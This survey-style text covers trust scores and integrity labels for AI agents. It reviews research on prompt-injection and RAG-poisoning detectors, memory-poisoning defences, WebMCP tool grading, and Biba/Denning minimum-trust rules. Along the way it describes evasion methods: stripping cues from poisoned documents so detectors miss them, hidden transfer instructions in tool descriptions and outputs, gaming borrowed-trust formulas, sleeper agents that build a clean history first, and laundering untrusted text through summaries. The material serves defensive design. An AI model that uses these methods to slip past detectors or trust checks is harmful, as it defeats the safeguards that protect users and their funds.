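A detector can rank items perfectly and still miss every attack. Suppose it scores every attack 0.04 and every harmless email 0.01. Its AUC, which measures only the ranking, is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors both on their ranking and on their decisions at thresholds that produce few false alarms.

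Shire and Kim's best detector had an AUC of 0.998 on ordinary test data, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions. Among thresholds that still performed well on the ordinary data, the lowest false positive rate on these prompts was 23% on average. In one training run, about a third of a larger set of such prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so they looked like clear attacks. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms.

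The team trained this detector five times with different random starting values. The threshold that worked best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The choice of threshold made little difference on the ordinary test data, because few scores fell between those extremes. But the wide range shows that the firm can't copy a threshold from one version of a detector to the next, even if the two have nearly the same AUC.

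In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied how well a fixed threshold works when the attacks change slightly. They tested ten defences that filter poisoned documents out of RAG systems, including three versions of their own detector that differed only in the threshold. The documents came from four collections covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law.

The poisoned documents had features that made them easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the user's question word for word at the start of each poisoned document. In the medical collection, the poisoned documents were also much shorter than the real ones. Kumar and Sahaym removed these features but kept the false claims:

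| Detector and collection | Change to the poisoned documents | AUC before and after | Missed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, general knowledge | Question removed | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19% → 76% |
| Their own, medicine | Shuffled words added to match the normal length | 1.000 → 0.953 | 0% → 98.6% |
| Their own, medicine | Question removed and normal text added to match the normal length | 1.000 → 0.503 | 0% → 100% |

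In the second row, the ranking remained good, but the detector missed nearly all the longer versions. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the added length pushed their scores below the threshold. Most still scored higher than the real documents, and a threshold that flagged 5% of the real documents would have reduced the misses to 32%.

In the third row, the ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold could help. That attack was also less dangerous, because the RAG system retrieved only 18% of the changed documents for the questions they targeted.

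Kumar and Sahaym tried to repair the threshold by basing it on the scores of real documents. For poisoned documents that they had lengthened with normal text but that still contained the question, the new threshold lowered the miss rate from 98% to 75% and raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points. When they also removed the question, the new threshold lowered the miss rate by only about 3 percentage points.

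They also tested the cost-based threshold, with an attack costing between 1 and 20 times as much as a false alarm. In at least 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, it gave the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 0.5. In five of these, the two costs were equal, so the thresholds were identical. In the others, the easily recognised features had pushed the scores to the extremes, leaving almost none between the two thresholds. The cost-based threshold helped where the scores were more spread out. For longer poisoned documents in the legal collection, it reduced the total cost of errors per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585.

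The most dramatic result comes from a detector that Kumar and Sahaym built themselves, and the tests used only 40 questions per collection. A different type of model, trained on the same features, missed none of the lengthened medical documents as long as they still contained the question. But TrustRAG, a published defence, missed none of the medical documents before the same lengthening with shuffled words and 83% afterwards, so the problem isn't limited to one detector. It may also be hard to see in published results, because 12 of the 21 evaluations of such defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed did not report a false positive rate at the threshold in use.

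### A memory defence with two opposite failures

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built a defence for a medical records assistant that shows what can go wrong when a trust score controls what an agent remembers. A guard model first checks each candidate memory entry for safety and relevance, and the software lowers the trust score by a fixed amount for each failed check. A second layer adjusts the score by searching for known poisoning phrases and comparing the answer with the correct one from the dataset. It can also rerun the code in an isolated environment.

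An entry that fails a critical check stays out of memory, whatever its score. Stored entries lose trust with age. When the assistant looks for examples, the software leaves out entries whose trust has fallen below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

The team sent the assistant 101 attack queries in each of two runs. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the defence was too strict. The software rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the assistant's memory empty, so it was safe from poisoning but couldn't learn anything. The scores averaged 0.28 and never exceeded 0.4. The software counted only two of the 101 attack queries among the rejected entries, which suggests that most of those entries were harmless. A lower threshold might have let some of them through, but the team doesn't report whether the harmless entries scored higher than the two attacks.

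In the Gemini-2.0-Flash run, the trust scores were too high. The software stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them attacks, and all 82 had a score of 1.0, so no threshold could separate the attacks from the legitimate entries. In a simulation, filtering at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 also kept all 82.

A cost-based threshold would have failed here too. If the trust score is read as a probability, 1.0 means that an attack is impossible, so the expected harm from storing the entry is zero, however damaging an attack would be. But 66% of the entries with this score were attacks. At that rate, the software should have rejected them all unless storing an attack did less than about half as much harm as rejecting a harmless entry. The 66% partly reflects how many attacks the team sent, and would be lower in normal use. However, the defence could compare answers with the correct ones, an advantage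 a real assistant usually lacks.

### Fixed conditions, scores and history

NIST calls the process that decides whether to grant an access request a "trust algorithm", and classifies these algorithms in two ways. The first is by whether they are criteria-based, using fixed conditions, or score-based, as described earlier.

Fixed conditions work well when the firm knows exactly what it requires. For example, it could allow automatic payments only to account numbers that an employee has confirmed by phone. This rule needs no calibrated probability, and an attacker can't get around it with convincing wording. It is also easy to explain to an employee whose payment the software has stopped, but it treats small and serious doubts the same way.

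NIST suggests that a request with a low score might receive reduced access instead of a refusal, such as permission to read a file but not change it. Similarly, the firm's assistant could summarise a doubtful email but not save its contents to memory. NIST's separate thresholds for each resource also fit the cost-based rule, because a wrong decision does more damage with some resources than with others.

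NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which judge each request alone, from contextual ones, which consider recent behaviour as well. Singular algorithms are faster and need no stored history, but they can miss an attacker who uses a stolen account to make only requests that its owner is allowed to make. In NIST's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. If the same account suddenly opens more than 100, each request may be legitimate on its own, but the total suggests that someone is stealing data.

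The history can also raise the requirements for a single request. If an accountant who usually works office hours tries to open the financial system at night from an unfamiliar place, the system can require more confidence before granting access. The firm could do the same when its assistant, which normally pays two new suppliers a month, tries to pay five in one afternoon.

NIST considers contextual algorithms the better choice where the infrastructure allows them, mainly because they can detect stolen accounts and dishonest insiders. These algorithms need a record of what each user and program has done, and someone has to decide what counts as normal. They also shouldn't ask for confirmation when behaviour matches a person's usual work, because NIST warns that constant requests make a system hard to use. An agent's usual behaviour may be harder to define than an employee's, since its tasks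 can change from day to day. A patient attacker can also build up a harmless history first, as the "sleeper" agent did in the test by Nipu and colleagues.

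## Should trust be one number, a few levels or several separate values?

The firm could use one trust score for both summaries and invoices, with a different threshold for each, because both decisions concern the same threat, fraudulent mail. When decisions concern different threats, one number may not be enough, whatever thresholds the firm sets.

### What one number is good for

A single number puts all items in order, so an employee with time to check ten emails can choose the ten with the lowest scores. The firm can log the numbers and notice when the average for one supplier falls. It can also exchange them with other companies, whose software needs only the scale and a definition of what the number refers to.

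One number also makes better use of scarce evidence. If the firm has checked three invoices and two delivery dates from a new supplier, a single score uses all five results, while separate scores would use three for invoices and two for delivery dates.

One score is enough if and only if the firm's permissions are nested, meaning that for any two actions, the items it allows for one include all the items it allows for the other. Thresholds on a single score always produce nested permissions. For example, an email that passes the 0.995 threshold for a payment also passes the 0.833 threshold for a summary. Conversely, if the permissions are nested, the firm can score each item by the number of actions it allows for that item, then set a threshold for each action that reproduces every decision.

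Decisions about one threat are normally nested, because a more dangerous action simply calls for a lower probability of attack.

### A case that no single score can handle

Now suppose the assistant also writes public posts for the firm's website. Payments may rely only on trusted information, and posts may contain only information that isn't confidential. Two items show the problem:

| Item | Trusted | Confidential | Payments may use it | Posts may use it |
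|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: a customer's bank details from the firm's database | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Y: a stranger's product review on a public website | No | No | No | Yes |

Let s be any trust score, and let each action have its own threshold. The software allows an action if the item's score reaches that action's threshold. To get payments right, the firm needs:

s(X) ≥ payment threshold > s(Y)

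So X must score higher than Y. To get posts right, it needs:

s(Y) ≥ post threshold > s(X)

So Y must score higher than X, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on how the software computes s, so better detectors or different weights would not help.

The firm might reverse the test for posts, so that the software allows a post when the score is low. This works for X and Y but fails with two more items. Z is the firm's published price list, which is trusted and public, so both actions may use it. W is a confidential offer from an unknown sender, so neither action may use it. Allowing both actions for Z requires a payment threshold no higher than the post threshold, but refusing both for W requires a payment threshold above the post threshold.

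A single number could still encode both facts, such as 1 for "trusted and confidential" and 2 for "untrusted and public". But a higher number would no longer mean safer, and the software would have to decode it before each decision.

The proof applies to a score that software computes once per item and then reuses. The firm could compute a new score for each item and action, but it would then have to store trust and confidentiality separately until it knew the action. FIDES, a system that tracks data through an agent's steps, keeps separate integrity and confidentiality labels for this reason.

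### Vectors and partial orders

A vector is a list of separate values, such as one for trust and one for openness, where a high openness means that the item isn't confidential. The four items might have these vectors:

- X, the bank details: (0.9, 0.1)
- Y, the review: (0.2, 1.0)
- Z, the price list: (0.9, 1.0)
- W, the confidential offer: (0.2, 0.1)

One vector ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as high on every component. Z therefore ranks above the other three, and W ranks below them. X and Y are incomparable because X is higher on trust and Y is higher on openness. An order that leaves some pairs incomparable is called a partial order. A single score gives a total order, in which any two items are either ranked or tied.

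A policy for vectors sets a condition for each component that matters to an action. Payments might require a trust of at least 0.8, and posts might require an openness of at least 0.9. For a post that announces a price, the firm might require both. Only Z of the four meets both conditions.

If an item fails a condition, the firm also knows what to do. It can phone the source if trust is low, and remove the confidential details if openness is low. An employee who saw only a single score of 0.4 would not know which of these to try.

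### What separate values cost

Separate values need more thresholds. If the firm has ten kinds of action and five components, it may have to set 50 thresholds instead of ten. Testing also becomes harder, because even three levels per component would give 243 combinations. Each added condition also causes some false alarms, as each added signal does under the minimum rule.

Separate values also make items harder to rank. If two items have independent random values, the chance that one scores at least as high as the other on every component is 50% with two components but only about 6% with five, so a partial order would leave most pairs unranked.

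But software often has to rank items, for example to choose which 15 memories the model will read. Developers then tend to combine the components into one number, perhaps without noticing that a high value in one component can again make up for a low value in another. Karunanidhi's memory system Aegis did this when it added each channel's trust to similarity. It is safer to apply the conditions first and then rank the remaining items by a single component. This prevents one component from making up for another, although a strict condition can still remove useful evidence.

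### When there is too little evidence for each value

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examined whether separate scores are worth having when a system must choose an agent for each task. They used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents each paired one of several designs with an older model, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and all had attempted the same 168 tasks involving seven apps.

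The best agent differed from app to app. One was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. Giving every task to the agent with the best overall record produced an average result of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784. An ideal choice for each task would have raised it to 0.933, so choosing by app achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

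Even that gain may be partly due to chance. The comparison used the same results to choose the agents and to evaluate them, so choosing by app could never do worse than choosing overall. Xia and Wang repeated the comparison on four other sets of tasks. The gain was 0.010 with about 48 results per agent and app, but 0.059 to 0.089 with 9 to 12 results. They attribute the larger gains to lower correlations between the agents' skills in those sets, but random variation is also greater with fewer results and would produce the same pattern.

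To cope with sparse evidence, a separate score can borrow results from related skills. Xia and Wang count each borrowed result at a fraction β of a direct one:

phone score = (direct successes + β × related successes) / (direct attempts + β × related attempts)

In a simulation with very different agents and one result per agent and skill, the chosen agent fell short of the best one by an average of 0.176 without borrowing and 0.107 with it.

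However, an attacker can exploit this. If an agent has successfully completed at least one note-taking task but has never attempted a phone task, the direct terms are zero and β cancels out, leaving a perfect phone score. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data with β = 0.1, it received the phone tasks although it could not do them, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94.

Limiting the number of borrowed results would not prevent this, since one is enough. Refusing to borrow for any agent that had never attempted the target skill reduced the shortfall to 0. The attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing. By the formula, 24 successful note-taking tasks and one failed phone task would still give a phone score of 0.71, and 100 note-taking successes would raise it to 0.91.

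A single overall score would not be safer, because it gives every result full weight, whatever the skill. An agent with only note-taking successes would also have a perfect overall score. The firm can avoid both problems by keeping the scores separate and treating a missing value as missing, but many new agents would then have no score.

### Three levels in WebMCP-Phalanx

A few ordered levels are simpler to use than a decimal score. Employees can remember what each level means, and the software needs only one rule per level. Levels also don't imply that the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 is meaningful. But levels still form a single scale, so the proof about X and Y applies to them too. X would need a higher level than Y for payments and a lower one for posts.

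The tool-grading system by Lee and colleagues shows how such levels can work. It is designed for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. The browser bases each grade on the tool's credential, what the tool declares it will do, and what it actually does:

| Level | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Valid credential, and behaviour matches the declaration | The agent may use the tool directly |
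| Yellow | Valid credential, but the tool declares that it changes its environment | A brief check of its text comes first |
| Red | No valid credential, or the browser has observed undeclared behaviour | The system isolates or blocks the tool |

For example, a tool described as only reading data drops to red if it sends some of that data over the network. The design allows asking the user only at the red level, so that she doesn't get constant requests.

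The origin check acts as a veto, since a tool without a valid credential is rated red whatever it declares. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an advertising script that shares the shop's web origin, because the script also gets a valid credential.

The labels alone provided almost no protection against hidden instructions. Each count in the table is out of 80 attacks:

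| Place of the instructions | Successes without a defence | Successes with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 69 | 71 |
| Tool's output | 42 | 38 |

The attack on descriptions worked because the malicious tools had valid credentials. The output attack also benefited from timing, because the browser assigns the label when a page registers the tool, before the tool has produced any output. The separate model that read the text stopped nearly all these attacks.

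The credentials did solve the problem they were designed for. A script could remove or replace another script's tools in all 20 trials without them and in none with them. Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers record which script registered each tool and that websites declare which scripts they trust, so that scripts from the same origin can be distinguished. They did not test either measure.

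A label also has to apply to text a tool has already produced. In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the tool reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70% (two fewer runs in 20), because the instructions remained in the agent's conversation history. No attack succeeded when the full system was active and also invalidated the labels of the old outputs.

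The three levels hide some important differences. Red can mean that a credential is missing or that the browser has detected a tool doing something it didn't declare, and the second is much stronger evidence of an attack. Yellow describes what a tool can do rather than how trustworthy its source is. If the browser passed on the reasons along with the level, the agent could use the level for routine decisions and the reasons for difficult ones.

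### How much evidence is behind a score

Two sources can have the same score even if one is new and the other has a long record of mixed results. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* introduced subjective logic, which can express this difference. It replaces a single probability with three values that add up to 1: belief that a statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty.

The values can come from counting past results. If a source has given r good and s bad results, the usual formulas are:

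belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

To get back to one number, Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

expected value = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate here is the probability that a source is good before there is any evidence about it. With a base rate of 0.5, the firm might have these four sources:

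| Good results | Bad results | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 74 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The first two sources have the same expected value, but the firm knows much more about the second. If every long-run success rate seemed equally likely at first, there is now a 95% probability that the second source's rate lies between about 40% and 60%. For the new source, the range is 2.5% to 97.5%.

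One more bad result would lower the new source's expected value from 0.50 to 0.33, but the experienced source's only to 0.495. The firm should therefore find out more about the new source, for example by phoning it or starting with a small order. The firm would learn little from another test of the experienced source, so it would do better to limit what the assistant may do with that source's information, or to look for what distinguishes the good results from the bad ones.

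If the firm must make a single decision and can't learn anything first, the difference doesn't matter. Both sources have the same expected cost, because the cost-based threshold uses only the probability. Knowing the uncertainty helps when the firm can ask, wait or deal with the source again.

Jøsang notes that reducing the three values to an expected value removes information, and that infinitely many combinations can give the same number. Sorting sources by expected value therefore requires another rule for ties, such as preferring the source with less uncertainty.

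The result also depends on the base rate, which entirely determines the score of a new source. In an example by Jøsang, a belief of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give an expected value of 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be 0.60. If the firm set the base rate to 0.999 because 99.9% of its mail is harmless, every unknown sender would start at 0.999, above established suppliers with a few mistakes on their record.

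The other choice is the prior weight, which is the number 2 in the formulas. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that a higher weight means more evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. After eight good results and no bad ones, the uncertainty is 0.20 with a weight of 2 and 0.56 with a weight of 10. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to trust in neural networks, uses a weight above zero so that some uncertainty always remains.

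The counts must also come from separate observations. If two departments each report the same ten invoices and the software counts them as 20, the uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.09 without any new evidence. The three values also cannot reveal a "sleeper" that behaves well only to gain trust.

### Distrust and lack of trust

Subjective logic separates ignorance from evidence, but because the three values must add up to 1, strong belief rules out strong disbelief. Victor, De Cock and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a Provenance-Preserving Trust Model in Agent Networks*, argue that this leaves no room for contradictory evidence. They use a pair of values instead, one for trust and one for distrust, and each can range from 0 to 1 whatever the other is:

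| Trust | Distrust | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Full trust |
| 0 | 1 | Full distrust |
| 0 | 0 | Ignorance |
| 1 | 1 | Contradiction |

In one of their examples, an agent looking for an efficient web service asks a second agent about two services. The second agent completely distrusts one and has never heard of the other, so both get 0 on a scale that measures only trust. The first agent would treat them alike, although it should avoid the distrusted service and could ask someone else about the unknown one.

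In another example, one friend recommends a dentist and another warns against him. Averaging their opinions would give 0.5, the same score as two lukewarm recommendations. The firm would face a similar contradiction if an email about a new bank account carried the supplier's valid signature but the supplier said on the phone that nothing had changed. A middling score would hide the possibility that someone has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

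Subtracting distrust from trust to get one number still loses information. Victor and colleagues describe a recommender that trusts somebody to degree 0.5 and distrusts them to degree 0.2. Subtraction gives 0.3, which doesn't show that the recommender has evidence on both sides, or how much is unknown.

They therefore order the pairs in two ways. The trust order ranks a pair higher if it has at least as much trust and no more distrust, and the knowledge order ranks it higher if it has at least as much of both. Both orders are partial, meaning that some pairs can't be compared. For example, ignorance and contradiction can't be compared in the trust order, but in the knowledge order ignorance is the lowest pair and contradiction the highest.

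The pairs also need a rule for passing on recommendations. One cautious rule multiplies both the trust and distrust values in a recommendation by the trust in the recommender. If the firm trusts its accountant to degree 0.8 and she rates a supplier (0.5, 0.2), the firm's rating of the supplier becomes (0.40, 0.16). Both values fall, so the firm knows less about the supplier than the accountant does.

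It is less clear how the firm should treat a recommendation from somebody it distrusts. Victor and colleagues consider both ignoring it and believing the opposite. They based their rules on their own intuitions and had not yet tested them with people. For security, ignoring the recommendation seems safer. If software treated the opposite as true, an attacker could make it distrust an honest supplier by recommending that supplier from an account the software already distrusted.

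The objection to subjective logic is strongest when each piece of evidence is a graded opinion. With simple counts, a mixed record already produces high belief and high disbelief with little uncertainty. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) also distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, conflicting evidence. Either format would let the firm treat an unknown sender differently from one with conflicting evidence.

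### AGTP-TRUST: one score with optional components

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, proposes a format for exchanging trust scores between organisations that use AGTP, a proposed protocol for AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 03, dated 30 October 2026, is not an IETF standard and has no place in the IETF's publication process. It expires on 3 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Hood describes it as an early draft in which several parts are placeholders.

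The idea resembles a credit score. An issuer collects evidence about an agent and signs a score between 0 and 1, which other organisations can use in their own decisions. The issuer can also publish separate values for five components:

- provenance, the strength of the evidence for the agent's identity
- attestation, technical evidence about how the agent runs
- behavioural history, such as how often it exceeded its permissions
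- peer reputation
- compliance with policy

In the draft's example, the agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behaviour, 0.85 for compliance and no value for reputation. The overall score is 0.78, lower than the four values' average of 0.825. Issuers may use any formula, though Hood advises against a simple average because good behaviour should not offset a weak identity. The draft doesn't require issuers to follow this advice or to publish the components. The overall score applies unless the recipient chooses to weight the components itself.

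This freedom undermines one of the main advantages of a single number. Two issuers can give the same agent different scores, and a 0.78 from one may not mean the same thing as a 0.78 from the other. Recipients can compare scores reliably only if they know the issuers' methods, which Hood recommends publishing.

The format does keep identity separate from the score, by giving each agent an identity tier. Tier 1 means that a cryptographic check has confirmed the agent's identity, tier 2 that an organisation has merely claimed the agent, and tier 3 that the agent is experimental. A tier 1 agent can score 0.30 because of bad behaviour, while a tier 2 agent can score 0.85. The tier also caps permissions, since a tier 2 agent without an additional certificate may only make simple queries, however high its score.

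The score must also include the time it was calculated. Hood recommends accepting scores up to 24 hours old for reading data but only up to 30 seconds old for purchases. However, for agents that make purchases, the draft recommends only that issuers update scores at least every five minutes. An issuer that updated scores every five minutes would have a recent enough score for purchases only 10% of the time.

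Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents, so the overall score can't distinguish an agent with no history from one with a mixed record. A missing value for behavioural history might reveal the difference, but it can also mean that the calculation is pending or that the component does not apply. Publishing the number of observations would be clearer. The neutral starting score also gives an agent with a score of 0.30 a reason to register again under a new name, which Xia and Wang call whitewashing. A strict identity check makes this harder but can't prevent it if the attacker has access to another verified identity.

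### The Belief Trust Score: one product of three values

The Belief Trust Score in the survey by Shi and colleagues rates the information an agent is working from. It multiplies three values between 0 and 1:

belief trust = provenance × certainty × consistency

Provenance is highest for instructions from the system and the user, and lowest for unverified outside content. Certainty measures how confident the model is, usually based on the probabilities it assigns to its output. Consistency measures whether the model reaches the same conclusion when it reasons about a question several times.

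Since none of the values exceeds 1, the product cannot be higher than the provenance value, so provenance acts as a cap, as in Singh's rule. But every additional component below 1 lowers the product. Three values of 0.9 give 0.73, so a threshold chosen for one component would be too strict for three.

Shi and colleagues then combine this score with a second product for the planned action, which covers the trustworthiness of the tool and the safety of what it returns. They divide the result by the action's risk:

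safety margin = (belief trust × intent trust) / risk

The risk is the highest of three values, which measure how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how widely its effects could spread. The system runs the action if the margin is high, asks the user if it is in the middle, and blocks the action if it is low.

In one of their case studies, an advert on a web page contains hidden instructions to make a bank transfer. The software reads the text with a certainty of 0.9, but the page has a provenance score of only 0.1, so the belief trust is 0.09. The calculation does not include consistency. With an intent trust of 0.3 and a risk of 1.0, the margin is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5.

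A provenance of 0.9 and a certainty of 0.1 could also give 0.09, for instance if the firm's own scanned contract were hard to read. A better scan might fix that, but it would not make the advert trustworthy. An agent that received only the product could not tell the two cases apart.

Shi and colleagues chose the values in this example themselves, and the result would be the same at any level of trust. With a risk of 1.0, even perfect trust would give a margin of only 1.0, so the system would also have stopped a transfer that the user had ordered. Their other case study, in which a phone assistant buys tickets by tapping the screen too fast, has the same problem. The risk is 0.9, so the margin can't exceed 1.11, which is below the threshold of 1.2. The case studies therefore illustrate the calculation but don't test whether it can separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

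The safety margin, however, can handle the bank details X and the public review Y because it keeps trust and confidentiality separate until the action is known. Suppose trust is 1 for X and 0.2 for Y, and the threshold for the margin is 1.5. If the firm rates the risk of a payment at 0.6, the margin is 1.67 for X and 0.33 for Y, so the assistant may pay using X but not Y. If the firm rates the risk of publishing at 1 for X and 0.1 for Y, the margins are 1 and 2, so the assistant may publish Y but not X.

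## Why does derived content take the lowest trust among its sources?

When the assistant pays the invoice on Thursday, it acts on a note it wrote from Monday's mail rather than the mail itself. The note is derived content, which is content that a system produces from other content. Summaries, stored memories and the arguments of tool calls are all derived content, and each needs its own trust level.

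The minimum rule, which is about fifty years old, gives derived content the lowest trust level among its sources. A summary of a trusted database record and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted. Systems that apply the rule attach to each piece of data an integrity label that records how far its sources are trusted not to come from an attacker.

### Biba's low-water mark

Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, published an integrity model for military computers in 1977. Earlier work had concentrated on secrecy, or who may read a file, but Biba was concerned with who may change it. For example, a database of interstate transport routes contains no secrets, but its contents must be correct because logistics programs rely on it in a national emergency.

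In his model, every program and every file has an integrity level. Under a policy that he called the low-water mark, reading can lower a program's level:

new level = min(program's current level, level of the file it reads)

A program may modify only files at or below its own level. If a program starts at the top level and reads one file from the lowest level, it can then write only to files at the lowest level. Biba proved that if information can travel from one file to another through a chain of programs of any length, the last file's level is no higher than the first file's.

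Biba also considered letting the program write to any file and lowering that file's label instead. He thought this unsuitable for a whole computer system, because it reveals bad changes but doesn't prevent them. Agent systems often work in a similar way, but they add a check before each risky action, so a low label can still stop a payment.

People now usually use "the Biba model" to mean strict integrity, a policy that forbids a program to read anything below its own level. The firm could not use this policy because an assistant trusted to make payments could never open outside mail.

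### Denning's argument

In 1976, a year before Biba's report, Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that a rule like the minimum follows from two modest requirements.

Denning sorts data into classes and specifies which classes may flow into which others. Suppose a program combines a value a from class A with a value b from class B. The result also needs a class, and the requirements are these:

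- Data from A and data from B must each be allowed to flow into the result's class. Otherwise a program might be allowed to compute c = a + b but not c = a, although the two are the same when b is zero.
- If A and B may each flow into some class C, their combination may flow there too. A program could copy a and b into C separately and combine them there, so a ban would achieve nothing.

Together they allow only one class for the derived content, the least restricted one into which both sources may flow. Denning calls a set of classes a lattice if every pair has such a class and also a most restricted class that may flow into both.

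Denning wrote mainly about secrecy, but the argument also applies to trust. A system can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, but not the reverse, so data may flow from trusted to untrusted. Only the untrusted class can receive both kinds of data. A higher label for the combination would let web text pass as trusted, and a lower one would be stricter than the sources require.

### Two names for one operation

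Some papers on agents say that derived content takes the "join" of its sources' labels, and others say the "meet" or the minimum, but they usually mean the same thing. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, points out that which end of a lattice is drawn at the top is only a convention. Secrecy models let information flow upwards and Biba's model lets it flow downwards, but turning Biba's lattice upside down makes the two identical.

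| Which labels the author writes as higher | Name of the operation | Trusted combined with untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| More trusted ones | Meet, greatest lower bound or minimum | Untrusted |
| Less trusted ones | Join, least upper bound or maximum | Untrusted |

The terms also vary because many systems track secrecy alongside trust. *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's actions at its boundary with the rest of the computer, uses the meet for integrity and the join for confidentiality. *APPA* (2026) uses the meet for both, because it represents secrecy as the set of people who may read something and ranks smaller sets lower. If the owner and the accountant may read one document, and the owner and the sales manager may read another, only the owner may read a text based on both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also takes the overlap of readers but calls it a join.

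When a label has several values, the minimum applies to each value separately, so the result can rank below every source. Suppose the assistant combines the customer's bank details, which are trusted and confidential, with the stranger's review, which is untrusted and public. The result is untrusted because of the review and confidential because of the bank details. The assistant could use the bank details in a payment and the review in a website post, but it may not use the result in either.

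### Five levels and a provenance graph

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, gives a version of the rule for agents that use tools. It has five trust levels, which are easier to follow with numbers:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| 5 | System instructions, which the operator writes |
| 4 | The user's messages |
| 3 | Output of trusted tools, such as a signed response from a known service |
| 2 | Output of untrusted tools, such as text from a web page |
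| 1 | Tool descriptions |

Tool descriptions come last because whoever runs the tool's server writes them, and a manipulated description can change which tools the agent picks and how it uses them.

The software records the agent's work as a provenance graph, a network of points and arrows. The points include tool calls, the data they return and the separate fields of that data. An arrow leads from each call to the data it returned, and from each piece of data to any later call that uses it as an argument. The ancestors of a call are all the points from which a path of arrows leads to it. Its trust level is:

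MinTrust(call) = the lowest source level among all data in the call's ancestors

By default, the system blocks a call whose level is below 3.

The calculation covers all of a call's ancestors, not just its immediate arguments, because each piece of data first gets a level from the tool that returned it. If a trusted formatting tool tidies text from a web page, its output gets level 3. The page is still an ancestor of any call that uses the tidied text, so the call gets level 2.

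Chinaei also states that trust never rises along an arrow, a property called monotonicity. If an arrow leads from u to v, then MinTrust(v) ≤ MinTrust(u), because every ancestor of u is also an ancestor of v, and adding members to a set can't raise its minimum.

Records often mix sources, so Chinaei allows a separate trust level for each field. In a contact record, the firm may have entered the name while the contact supplied the email address. A call that uses only the name then keeps the name's higher level.

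### From a web page to a payment

Suppose the owner has seen Monday's mail and asks the assistant to check the paper supplier's bank details. The assistant looks up the supplier in the firm's database and opens a web page that shows the new account number. It writes a summary and saves the note "paper supplier: new account number". On Thursday the owner asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and the assistant copies the number from the note.

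The table compares the minimum rule with a system that uses only the most recent channel. It counts the firm's summarising and memory tools as trusted and treats the owner's requests as data.

| Content or action | Derived from | Level by most recent channel | Level under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's request | – | 4 | 4 |
| Supplier's database record | – | 3 | 3 |
| Web page | – | 2 | 2 |
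| Summary | Request, record and page | 3 | 2 |
| Memory note | Summary | 3 | 2 |
| Thursday's request | – | 4 | 4 |
| Payment | Thursday's request and note | 3 | 2 |

Without the rule, the payment reaches level 3 and goes through. The web page lost its low-trust label when the assistant summarised it, and nothing restored it. Losing a low-trust label in a trusted intermediary is called laundering. With the minimum rule, the payment has level 2 and the system blocks it, even though the owner asked for it in person. Her request authorises paying the supplier but doesn't verify the account number.

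The risk is greatest between Monday and Thursday, because a graph that covers only one session ends when the session does. The label therefore has to stay attached to the note. *Kairos* requires that any place an agent writes to inherit the combined labels of everything the agent read before writing. An entry in the assistant's memory then keeps level 2 even if the agent restarts between those days.

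### Order, grouping and repetition

The minimum has three simple properties:

- Order doesn't matter: min(a, b) = min(b, a).
- Grouping doesn't matter: min(min(a, b), c) = min(a, min(b, c)).
- Repetition doesn't matter: min(a, a) = a.

Because of these properties, the software can keep one running label and update it after each new source, without storing the full list of sources or tracking the order in which the assistant read them. A summary of summaries gets the same label as one summary of all the originals.

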